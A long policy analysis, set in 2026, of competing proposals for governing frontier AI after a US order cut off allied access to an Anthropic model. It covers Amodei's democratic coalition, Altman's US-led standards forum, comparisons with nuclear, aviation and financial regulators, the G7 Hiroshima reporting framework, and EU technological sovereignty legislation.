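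An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages, and the government can support those it selects with financing and diplomacy. A consortium might offer a foreign health ministry a data centre, a model and hospital software in one contract. The ministry would get a working system sooner than if it assembled the parts itself, but it would depend on American suppliers for years.

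Some supporters of chip sales to China use this reasoning to argue that America wins by spreading its technology everywhere. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. His coalition would withhold Nvidia's H20 chip from China, but the Trump administration, after blocking sales of the chip there, let them resume in 2025. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump that China should depend on American-designed chips rather than do without them.

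The administration's closest equivalent to a coalition is Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg of the State Department organised the group to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to *Pax Silica* (2026) in Socialist Voice, an Irish left-wing paper. Qatar joined in January, but Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* dates Israel's accession to the same 48 hours. By late June the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. Taiwan takes part in the group but has not signed the declaration.

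Members of Pax Silica have made each other few enforceable promises. Their declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to bind them as one would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The Philippine government has proposed a technology corridor with chip design in Manila, data centres in Batangas and possibly a chip factory in Bulacan. In October the country's business leaders were still discussing where they might fit in, according to The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026).

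In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, the group's latest result, ten governments set out a shared understanding of which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They also resolved to create working groups and proposed five, on subjects such as supply chains, security and the adoption of AI in important industries. The text refers to "super intelligence" because Trump had told federal agencies in September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

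The signatories don't look much like a coalition of democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, signed. No member of the European Union did, and neither did Canada, although Carney had accepted the idea of American leadership in June. The ten signatories have capital, energy, factories or engineers to offer, which makes sense for a supply-chain group. Amodei would let less democratic countries join later, once they met the coalition's standards on surveillance and repression.

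The administration has done much less on testing than either executive proposes. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called this "self-policing" and the accord "morally binding", and it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Amodei and Hassabis are therefore asking allies to follow an American regulator that doesn't yet exist.

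### How far the chip advantage goes

Chinese developers remain close to the frontier despite their small share of the world's compute. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented computing power in foreign data centres, and the distillation of American models. If it is right, tighter and better-coordinated controls would widen the gap and strengthen the case for a coalition. If Chinese engineers are mostly getting more out of each chip, a ban would delay them less than Amodei hopes.

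Amodei accepts that the advantage is temporary. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese chips were about four years behind and would catch up in perhaps ten or twenty years, and that the controls might even stimulate China's own industry. He argues that the lead only has to last through the critical period. Hassabis expects a much shorter lead for some dangers. He told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist in open-source models that no government controls. Structured access can do little to contain such models, because anyone can download them.

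Some critics think the race itself is the danger. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argued in 2024 that the machines would be the only winner of an American race with China to build human-level AI. His essay, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) carried, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security. A coalition trying to stay ahead has a reason to skimp on safety work whenever its lead narrows.

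Amodei supports talks with China but thinks a deal is unlikely, because he finds it hard to imagine either government slowing down much when so much military and economic power is at stake. He sees more hope for a narrow agreement on AI systems that act against human interests, if strong evidence of that danger appears. A lead over China would also make it safer for the democracies to slow down together, and Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to arrange such a slowdown.

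### What June did to the offer

A country that joins the coalition gives up some independence and expects dependable access in return. The June order weakened that offer by requiring the same licence for a customer in Paris as for one in Beijing. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 governments were "quite annoyed and upset", and that Washington was "inaugurating an era" of using American AI as a weapon against its allies.

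Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the lunch that democracies needed access to the models to protect their critical infrastructure. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*, in National Technology News, relayed both remarks from the Financial Times.

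The two executives can reply that the June episode supports their plans. Hassabis called it "a bit of a wake-up call" and proof that Washington needs something more robust than improvised orders. Under Amodei's rules, officials would have needed an independent assessment before blocking Fable 5 and could not have acted out of political hostility. Such predictable rules would help allies as well as companies plan.

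It would still be an American rule. Neither plan lets an allied government vote on or appeal a decision to withhold a model. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". Any American company might say the same, but an ally has to consider what happens when its security interests conflict with America's. The coalition could solve this with a written guarantee, which Washington has not offered, that members keep access unless a joint body decides otherwise.

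### Who owns the standards

The companies asking for American leadership would also profit from it. One set of rules for all democracies would spare them the cost of satisfying a different regulator in each country, and excluding China would weaken some of their lowest-priced competitors. Axios reported that critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator, because the three largest developers already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

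Brookings, another Washington think tank, called Hassabis's proposal "obviously self-serving" but still urged the G7 to accept the offer and make it enforceable. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company proposing it. Hassabis would exempt less capable models, which protects most start-ups, and both plans would let an outside body delay the companies' own most valuable products. Funding is the harder problem. Hassabis wants the industry to pay because good testers and large-scale tests are expensive, but a regulator that depends on a few companies for its budget may hesitate to fail their models.

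Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, who was at the lunch, made the objection that matters most to Europe. He told Politico afterwards (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*) that the surest way for a company to become unassailable abroad is "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He said American companies tend to ask for trust, set the standards at home and then export them.

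Hassabis's plan shows how this could happen. The leading developers, most of them American, would help design the first tests. If the tests assumed that a company keeps its model on its own servers and can monitor every user, they would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, but Mistral, with its open-weight models, would have to change its business or argue for an exception. Mistral would also have to show its newest model to an American body weeks before release if it wanted American customers.

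Mensch has an interest here, since Mistral markets itself to European governments as the alternative to American suppliers. Another European at the lunch, Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia, thought common standards would have the greatest effect and be the easiest to agree on. Hassabis has also proposed, as a partial remedy, that the body eventually develop its own secret tests, so that the large developers cannot shape or train for them.

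The United States can enforce such standards only through access to its own market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asked why foreign companies would otherwise submit to American approval. Access to the American market may be reason enough for Mistral. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights and whose users are in Asia or Africa could ignore the body, and Beijing is already courting the same countries. On the day of the Évian lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to every country, Quartz reported.

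## The case for an international forum that sets shared standards

At the Évian lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke first among the company heads and called for an international forum. Two weeks later he published a more specific proposal, in which the United States would lead the forum and members would get access to the technology.

### Altman's proposal from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Altman's position was close to Amodei's. He wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI that the United States and its allies develop and share, and AI that authoritarian governments use to extend their power. According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024), he wanted a US-led coalition to protect its lead with strong security, build far more data centres and power plants, adopt clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and find ways for the world to set norms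 for AI. He gave ICANN as one example of how to set such norms.

In 2024 Altman worried mainly about hostile governments. At Évian he also warned the leaders about companies, including his own. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, in remarks released by OpenAI and reported in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*. He said that people in his industry know a lot about AI but "don't have any special wisdom about humanity", and that the citizens of the free world should make the rules. Axios reported that he later said no single lab should be making the decisions.

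He left open who would run the forum. Semafor reported that the executives and leaders discussed a body "potentially helmed by the US" that could set global standards. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that he hoped such standards would lead to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". That was a practical attraction for leaders whose countries had lost access to Fable 5 five days earlier. WGAU reported that Macron called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but was glad that Washington recognised the danger of frontier models.

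In the Financial Times on 1 July, Sam Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Under his proposal, government representatives, independent technical experts and others would set accepted standards and publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". It would also act as a check on the labs, whose commercial rivalry could otherwise lead to "unsafe racing".

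Altman's 2024 coalition already included American leadership and benefits for members. Under his newer proposal, the rules would also bind OpenAI and its competitors. He argued too that no single country should dominate AI, which is hard to reconcile with putting one country in charge. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard, which would in turn prepare a "US-led global framework". Other governments would join after American legislators had settled much of the content of the rules.

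Altman's promise of access depends on the same American guarantee that Amodei's coalition lacks. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request when Altman's article appeared.

If Washington gave that guarantee, a country that broke the rules would lose access to the models, a severe penalty if its banks and hospitals used them every day. Whoever decided that a country had broken the rules would therefore have a great deal of power. If American officials made that decision, members would be about as exposed as they were in June, while putting it to a vote of the members would mean the United States giving up a power it now holds alone.

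### Rules for company conduct

A forum of governments and technical experts would still leave out most of the people AI affects. Brookings wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer of common standards, but said on 1 July that governments and civil society would have to help write the standards and that someone would have to enforce them.

Most technical standards describe how products work together, and companies usually control how they are written. AI companies are already writing some, such as the Model Context Protocol, which standardises how a model connects to outside tools like a calendar or a database. This process works well for making products compatible, but it rarely addresses how those products affect the people who depend on them.

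Brookings therefore wants the same process to produce standards for how companies behave. A company that controls important models or computing power might have to let application developers connect to them, make computing power available to others, and accept audits of its conduct. This could benefit application companies such as Lovable, which depend on their suppliers' models. Industry and civil society would draft the standards together under government oversight.

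Without them, Brookings argues, the companies would get what they most want, a single market without conflicting national rules, while governments would only appear to have acted. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, but this proposal would cost them money, so their donations are little reason to distrust it.

The stronger objection is that a wider agenda makes agreement harder. Washington and Brussels might agree on how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but they are much less likely to agree on whether Google must share its computing power with competitors, since the Trump administration has so far asked AI companies to police themselves. If the forum began with safety tests and added rules on conduct later, the companies would have little reason to support those rules once they had their common technical standards.

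### How nuclear, aviation and financial bodies work

Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), global aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the aviation rules. Brookings cites two financial bodies, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering and terrorist financing.

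| Body | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Governments, in treaties and in agreements between each state and the agency | The agency's own inspectors | The agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| ICAO | A council of member governments | National regulators check airlines and aircraft, and ICAO audits the regulators | Other countries can refuse to let its airlines or aircraft in |
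| Basel Committee | Central banks and banking supervisors | National supervisors check banks, and the committee reviews each member's rules | A bank faces its own supervisor, and a country receives a poor published grade |
| FATF | Member governments | Experts from other countries | FATF puts the country on a public list, and banks elsewhere become wary of it |

The IAEA is the only one of the four that sends its own inspectors to the relevant sites. They count nuclear material, install cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. In 1993, after inspectors found that their measurements did not match North Korea's declarations, the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency detected the problem, but only governments could punish North Korea, and they did not prevent the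 test.

The nuclear system also offers something in return for inspections, as Altman's forum would. States that give up nuclear weapons and accept the agency's checks can receive civilian nuclear technology. But the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, accept fewer checks. They decide which of their civilian sites the agency may inspect, while other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material. An AI forum led by the country with the strongest models could easily become just as lopsided.

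In aviation, ICAO sets minimum standards, the regulator in the manufacturer's country certifies an aircraft, and other countries normally accept the certificate. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, China and the European regulators stopped relying on the American certificate and grounded the model before the American regulator did. Countries could protect themselves because they had kept the right to refuse an aircraft and had engineers who could judge it.

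The Basel Committee has no legal power over any bank. Its members agree on how much capital banks should hold against losses, and each country then writes the standard into its own law. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten founded the committee in 1974, although Brookings credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. That crisis led to Basel III, the committee's third set of rules. In 2014 the committee graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but European banks carried on much as before, so a large economy can evidently tolerate a bad grade.

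At Évian, Carney compared Altman's forum to a similar body, the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI official whom Semafor quoted. G20 leaders created the board after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial regulators, but it also cannot force countries to act. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has more influence, although its recommendations are not a treaty. When a country is on one of its public lists, foreign banks ask more questions, take longer over payments or refuse business. The United Arab Emirates went on the list for closer monitoring in 2022, strengthened its controls and came off two years later. Banks do most of the enforcing because they fear penalties from their own governments.

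### What an AI forum could copy

Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but, as SiliconANGLE points out, companies train frontier models inside data centres where outsiders can see very little. Servers training a dangerous model look the same as servers answering customers' questions. A company can also copy a trained model's weights onto ordinary storage devices and move them elsewhere.

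IAEA inspectors would therefore have less to find. They could count the chips in large data centres and compare the totals with sales records, which is feasible because a handful of companies supply most of the chips. This would show which organisations could train a frontier model, but not what they had trained. The count would also become less useful over time. If costs keep falling as fast as Amodei estimates, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres.

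A forum could copy aviation's rule that a product needs a certificate before it goes on sale. Testers would examine the finished model, as British and American officials did with Fable 5. But a company can use a powerful model internally for months before asking for a certificate. One of the four dangers that worry Amodei, AI that speeds up AI research, could arise entirely during that time. A company can also change a model far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so each certificate would quickly go out of date.

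Bank supervision is a better model for dealing with hidden training. Outsiders can't see a bank's bad loans either, so supervisors read its records, question its staff and punish false answers. An AI supervisor with similar powers could read training logs and the results of a company's own safety tests. The forum would write the standard and review how well each national supervisor applied it.

This arrangement needs a national supervisor with legal powers, and the United States, where most frontier developers are, doesn't have one. The European Commission already has such powers under the AI Act, so a shared standard might gain legal force in Europe before it does in the country leading the forum.

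An AI forum could enforce its standards without inspecting developers by adapting the approach of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF's member governments require banks to check their customers, and an AI forum could ask the same of cloud providers and chip sellers. For example, a provider could refuse to rent a very large number of chips to a developer that hadn't shown it met the forum's safety standards. Few companies can supply computing power on that scale, and they already know their biggest customers. But Google would be checking its own frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft would be checking Anthropic and OpenAI, in which they have invested heavily.

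Membership is another difference. China belongs to all four bodies, and the IAEA kept working through the Cold War with the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Lehane described Altman's idea at Évian as a forum for democratic countries. Such a forum could cover the strongest models but, like Hassabis's standards body, would have no authority over Chinese developers.

The research project AI100 concluded in November that rules for AI's risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*. It also found that both governments treat AI as a race they must win. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and China wants to build its own institutions, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes. Democracies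 could still agree on standards among themselves first and open them to others later. FATF, for example, began as a G7 initiative in 1989, and China joined in 2007.

### The Hiroshima AI Process as a test of voluntary reporting

The G7 already has a voluntary system that shows how much companies disclose without inspections. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks, protecting systems against theft and misuse, reporting publicly and marking AI-generated content, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The center is a civil society group that supports the process.

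The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the reporting. Companies answer questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The questions cover seven themes, including information security and how companies handle incidents. Companies of any size can take part, including those that only use AI systems others have built. G7 digital ministers praised the system in May as a "key multi-stakeholder platform".

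Figures for how many organisations take part seem to conflict because they count different things. The first responses came from 19 organisations in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the total reached 25 by the end of that year. When the OECD launched a simpler second version of the framework in May 2026, it listed 56 organisations that had promised to report (OECD, 2026). By the end of September, 31 organisations had submitted reports under the new version, and the OECD published them on 2 October. Four more followed in November.

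Only about 20 of the 56 had published a report under the new version by the end of November. Amazon and SoftBank had both reported in 2025 but were among those that had not. Mistral also promised a report but has not published one under either version. Ten of the 31 reports from October came from organisations that were not on the May list, including Anthropic. Five of the first 19 participants had not reported again. Participation has grown, but by much less than a jump from 19 to 56 suggests.

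The totals are also a poor guide to frontier AI because they include organizations that don't develop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported under both versions, and so has Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, reported in October. The OECD wants smaller companies to take part, and the reports may well help them manage AI better. But a government worried about another model like Mythos needs reports from perhaps half a dozen companies.

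Companies volunteered because they wanted to gain regulators' trust, influence future rules and reassure business customers, according to OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, which draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. A company with those aims has an incentive to describe its work favourably. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), who studied the first round for Brookings, found that the process was also useful inside the companies. They concluded that its flexibility encouraged a wide range of organisations to take part but also had drawbacks.

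The second version makes comparison easier by combining tick-box answers with written explanations, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Researchers can now count how many companies say they do something and then read how they do it. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents, and 20 of those report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model. This could show a regulator where common practice is weak and which companies to ask about it.

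Readers cannot learn whether the answers are true. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that a company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check the substance of its answers. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving false information or acting contrary to its report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem. Removal is the only penalty, and the OECD states that listing a company does not mean endorsing it or certifying that it follows the code.

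The reports also do not give anyone a right to use a model. Anthropic's first report had been public for more than a year when Washington cut off the company's foreign customers in June. That dispute was about whether a single jailbreak made a model too dangerous, which an annual description of company practices could not have settled.

CAIDP wants the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. It told the leaders in 2025 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". A smaller step would be to let national AI security institutes check companies' reports against their own tests. If a company reported strong protection against hacking requests and testers quickly broke through it, the forum would have a documented breach to act on. Reporting would then be riskier for the leading developers, and some might stop unless their governments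 required it.

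## The case for European technological sovereignty

Amodei's coalition and Altman's forum would both give Europe access to models that American companies keep on their own servers. Supporters of European technological sovereignty don't want to rely on this access, because the American government could end it overnight. They want Europe to have enough chips, cloud services and models of its own to get by if a supplier refuses to serve it, and to be able to reject a supplier's terms.

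The European Commission made technological sovereignty its policy on 3 June 2026, nine days before Washington's order to Anthropic. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defined sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while depending less on single suppliers and resisting foreign interference.

### Why dependence gives a supplier power

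A supplier that can cut off a customer can often win concessions just by threatening to do so. ECFR gives the example of Ukraine, whose army communicates through Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. American officials threatened to cut off its access unless Kyiv agreed to a deal over its minerals. Trump has also used tariffs to press the EU to weaken its digital rules, and Europeans fear that access to cloud services or AI models could become part of the same bargaining.

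Europe can lose access to American AI chips and models even when nobody in Washington wants to hurt it. The Biden administration's diffusion rule capped sales of AI chips to some EU members to stop chips from leaking to China. ECFR points out that the administration did not want to punish these countries, but did not care to negotiate an exemption. Lutnick's stated aim in June was similarly to keep models away from hostile intelligence services, and European users lost access as a side effect.

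ECFR's paper opens with an imaginary executive order of November 2026 that lets the president shut off American cloud and AI services to foreigners. In June 2026, Lutnick did part of this with a letter to one company. ECFR also worries about quieter restrictions, such as selling Europe a weaker version of a product. Trump has said any F-47 fighter jets sold to allies will be downgraded.

To reassure European customers, Microsoft has promised to go to court if Washington orders it to shut down its cloud services in Europe, and Amazon has set up a European cloud under local control. ECFR doubts that these measures would be enough, because the American parent companies must obey American law. Anthropic complied with the June order despite objecting strongly to it.

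The EU usually exerts power through its rules. Anu Bradford, a Finnish law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt European rules worldwide to avoid running separate versions of a product. *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* (Bradford, 2026) recalls that Altman once hinted OpenAI might leave the EU because of its rules, then withdrew the threat within days. Europe has real power over companies that want to sell there. But on 12 June Anthropic's own government forbade it to sell there, though the company wanted to, and no European regulation could change that.

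Dependence may also discourage Europe from enforcing its existing rules. In *Alberto Alemanno*, a November podcast interview from IEP Bocconi, Alemanno, who teaches EU law at HEC Paris, described a "chilling effect" on the Commission's competition and digital departments after Trump returned to office. He said the Commission had delayed a decision on Google that could bring a record fine. The Commission also faced tariff threats and company lobbying, so the delay is weak evidence that officials feared a technology cut-off. Alemanno thinks the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections have since weakened Washington's bargaining position.

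Supporters conclude that Europe needs alternatives it can actually switch to, which is harder than having them on the market. *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, argues that European products would help only marginally if customers had to drop a foreign supplier at short notice. A hospital that keeps its records on an American cloud might need months to move them, even if a French provider had room. For sovereignty to work in an emergency, some customers have to move beforehand, and governments can most easily start with their own contracts.

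### A full stack, "just enough" or selective sovereignty

Supporters of sovereignty disagree about how many layers of the technology "stack", from chips to applications, Europe should supply itself.

The most ambitious version covers every layer of the technology stack. CEPS's *A bold proposal to build the ‘EuroStack’* (2025), a commentary by people who co-wrote the original EuroStack report, proposed a fund of about €300 billion over ten years. The money would come from the EU, national governments, philanthropies and private investors, with an initial €10 billion for demonstration projects. The fund would also help prevent foreign takeovers of strategic firms, like those of DeepMind and the chip designer ARM. CEPS compares its figure with €280 billion for a single layer under the American CHIPS Act. This makes the plan look more modest than it is, because the American law set aside only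 about $53 billion for chips and authorised most of the rest for scientific research.

The movement named after this idea has since given up on complete replacement. In *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe*, the competition economist Caffarra (2026) speaks for the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, which nearly 500 companies support. She still wants Europe to have a larger share of every layer, but says that a complete replacement would cost more than €300 billion and that this figure already proves it unworkable. She expects private companies to build that share gradually, wherever they find European buyers. For example, Airbus has chosen the French cloud provider Scaleway, and the Dutch central bank has chosen StackIt, which belongs to the German group that owns Lidl. Caffarra accepts that Europe cannot currently match the top three American AI laboratories and sees better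 prospects in smaller, specialised models.

ECFR's "just enough" version of sovereignty ranks technologies by how much damage a cut-off would do. It therefore puts chips, cloud computing, AI and space ahead of phone operating systems and social media, which American companies also dominate in Europe.

Bradford argues for selective sovereignty in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), an essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent that begins with the June order. She wants a path between the illusion of total sovereignty and resignation to becoming a vassal. She had described much of it in May in an interview with El Español, *Anu Bradford* (2026). Europe would reduce the dependencies that could become economic or security weaknesses, and spread the rest among democracies such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. She would rather Europe win the race to use AI well,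 partly with smaller and open models, than the race to build the largest models. She also thinks Europe could do without some American products, such as the social network X.

Bradford and ECFR differ mostly in emphasis, since neither wants a complete European stack. But the June order exposed a limit to spreading purchases among friendly countries. Canada, Japan and South Korea lost access to Anthropic's models at the same time as France, and none of them had a comparable model to offer. Diversification works better for chips and cloud services than for frontier models, because nearly all the leading suppliers of those models are subject to one government.

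### The Commission's June package

The Commission's programme borrows from all three versions. It aims for progress towards "a full European technology stack" but rejects "isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling". It also calls for trade and investment deals with trusted partners. The programme consists of two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in the energy system.

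Europe makes about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. It depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The EU's first Chips Act, in force since 2023, mainly helped companies build factories. It attracted about €80 billion in announced investment, of which about €52 billion is going ahead.

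In 2025 Intel abandoned its planned plant in Magdeburg, even though Germany had offered nearly €10 billion in subsidies. The Chips Act 2.0 therefore also tries to find customers for European chips. It would bring chip designers together with industrial buyers, encourage public bodies to buy new European chips, and use the planned AI gigafactories (very large publicly supported computing centres) as a market for them. It would also speed up building permits and tighten monitoring of shortages.

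CADA addresses a shortage of data centres and reliance on a few foreign cloud providers, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). It would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. The conditions below follow the summary in Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

| Level | What the provider must show | Prospects for an American provider |
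|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stores and processes data on infrastructure in the EU | Good, if it uses European data centres |
| 2 | It is independent of non-EU countries and open about where its software comes from | Possible with a separate European operation |
| 3 | EU owners control it and its staff meet citizenship criteria, but the Commission can recognise providers from other countries | Uncertain |
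| 4 | It fully controls its software supply chain, and no non-EU country can interfere | Effectively none |

Each government would assess its uses of the cloud and decide which level each needs, with guidance from the Commission. A city might accept level 1 for its museum website and insist on level 4 for police files on organised crime. The Commission estimates that only 1 percent of public services need level 4, but level 3 could affect many more contracts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, has said that the American CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies, because it can compel them to hand over customers' data wherever they store it.

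CADA also directs public bodies to encourage open-source components and give weight to European added value when they buy. It includes a preference margin, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures*. Such a margin normally lets a favoured bid win even if it costs somewhat more.

The Commission estimates the extra investment needed at €120 billion for chips, about €200 billion for data centres by 2036, another €100 billion for its cloud and AI projects, and €2 billion for open source. The total is about €422 billion, well above the EuroStack figure that Caffarra dismissed. Private investors would have to provide most of the data centre money, which the Commission has not secured.

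Truth on the Market's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds* argues that CADA would not have helped when access to Fable 5 was lost on 12 June, because Washington cut off the models and CADA mainly governs the cloud services that organisations rent. The criticism is fair about that day, but a European cloud could still have kept an open-weight model running for customers who had already set one up, and CADA would give public bodies a reason to prepare this way.

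### Where the proposals stand

Neither law is in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on a text for each. The target is the second quarter of 2027 for the Chips Act 2.0 and the fourth quarter for CADA, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. The open-source strategy is a policy document and needs no vote. The Commission opened its call for gigafactories on 30 July, and in September it proposed another law, the European Innovation Act, to help young companies grow.

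Two members of the Parliament, Spanish conservative Diego Solier and Dutch Green Reinier van Lanschot, presented their draft changes to CADA on 11 November. They want every country to apply the levels the same way, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They worry about "label shopping", in which a provider seeks certification wherever it is easiest, and want accredited auditors to check compliance.

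techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports that the rapporteurs would also extend the assessments to private operators in critical sectors. The requirement would apply only to critical activities, so an electricity company might need a sovereign cloud for its grid controls but not for its payroll. The rapporteurs' draft is not yet the Parliament's position.

Much of the dispute will be over how to define digital sovereignty. An earlier European cloud project, Gaia-X, suffered because its members never agreed on what the term meant, as its chief executive later acknowledged. If CADA requires European ownership, it will reserve part of the market for European companies, but if it also counts performance and resilience, joint ventures with American companies could qualify.

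### France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the Commission

France has made the case most forcefully. After the June order, its minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, said that great powers now treat strategic technologies as instruments of power and that European digital sovereignty was "more than ever" a necessity. El HuffPost's *David Cormand, eurodiputado, sobre la batalla tecnológica por la IA* reported her remarks, which she made on French television. Macron promised more money for French AI while asking Washington for access to the blocked models. The two aims are compatible because French hospitals and banks need good cyber defences now and any French equivalent of Mythos is years away.

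Germany and France hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Macron said Europe refused to be a "vassal" of the United States or China, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted Europe to stop leaving digital technology to those two countries. The French and German governments set up a joint task force, and companies announced about €12 billion in investment. EU governments endorsed a non-binding declaration, prepared by Austria, that describes sovereignty as the freedom to act and choose independently while still working with partners.

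German practice is more mixed than the summit suggested. The army's IT company agreed in 2025 to use Google's cloud software on its own servers, cut off from the internet. A subsidiary of SAP, the largest German software company, offers Microsoft's services to public authorities from German data centres. The US government could not easily switch off such systems in a day, but they would still need American updates. How CADA treats them will matter a great deal to the German government.

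Italy has made a similar compromise. Its National Strategic Hub, a cloud service for public bodies, has Italian owners, including the defence company Leonardo, but offers services built on technology from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In early 2025, Giorgia Meloni's government also considered using Starlink for secure official communications, while other Europeans were looking for a replacement.

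The Dutch have more bargaining power, but they would also lose more in a trade war. In March 2025 their parliament urged the government to depend less on American cloud companies. That autumn the government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, citing fears that technology and production would leave Europe. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers ran short within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Commission cites the shortage as a reason to make more chips in Europe, but a government that takes control of a supplier can also quickly provoke the cut-off it fears, as happened here.

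Von der Leyen emphasised partnership at Évian, but in its June package the Commission, which she leads, complained of "unjustified or wide-ranging export controls" and of sanctions that hurt the EU and its members. That passage did not name Washington. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, so its president has good reason to use milder language than her officials do in their documents.

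### Inviting American companies in

Some Europeans who took the June order as a warning draw a different lesson from it. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, wants Europe to support its own AI laboratories but also to bargain for access to American models in case those laboratories fail. She notes that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States more than 75 percent. Under her plan, Europe would raise its share to 20 percent within five years, largely by becoming the best place for American companies to build, and would ask for firm agreements on access to frontier models in return.

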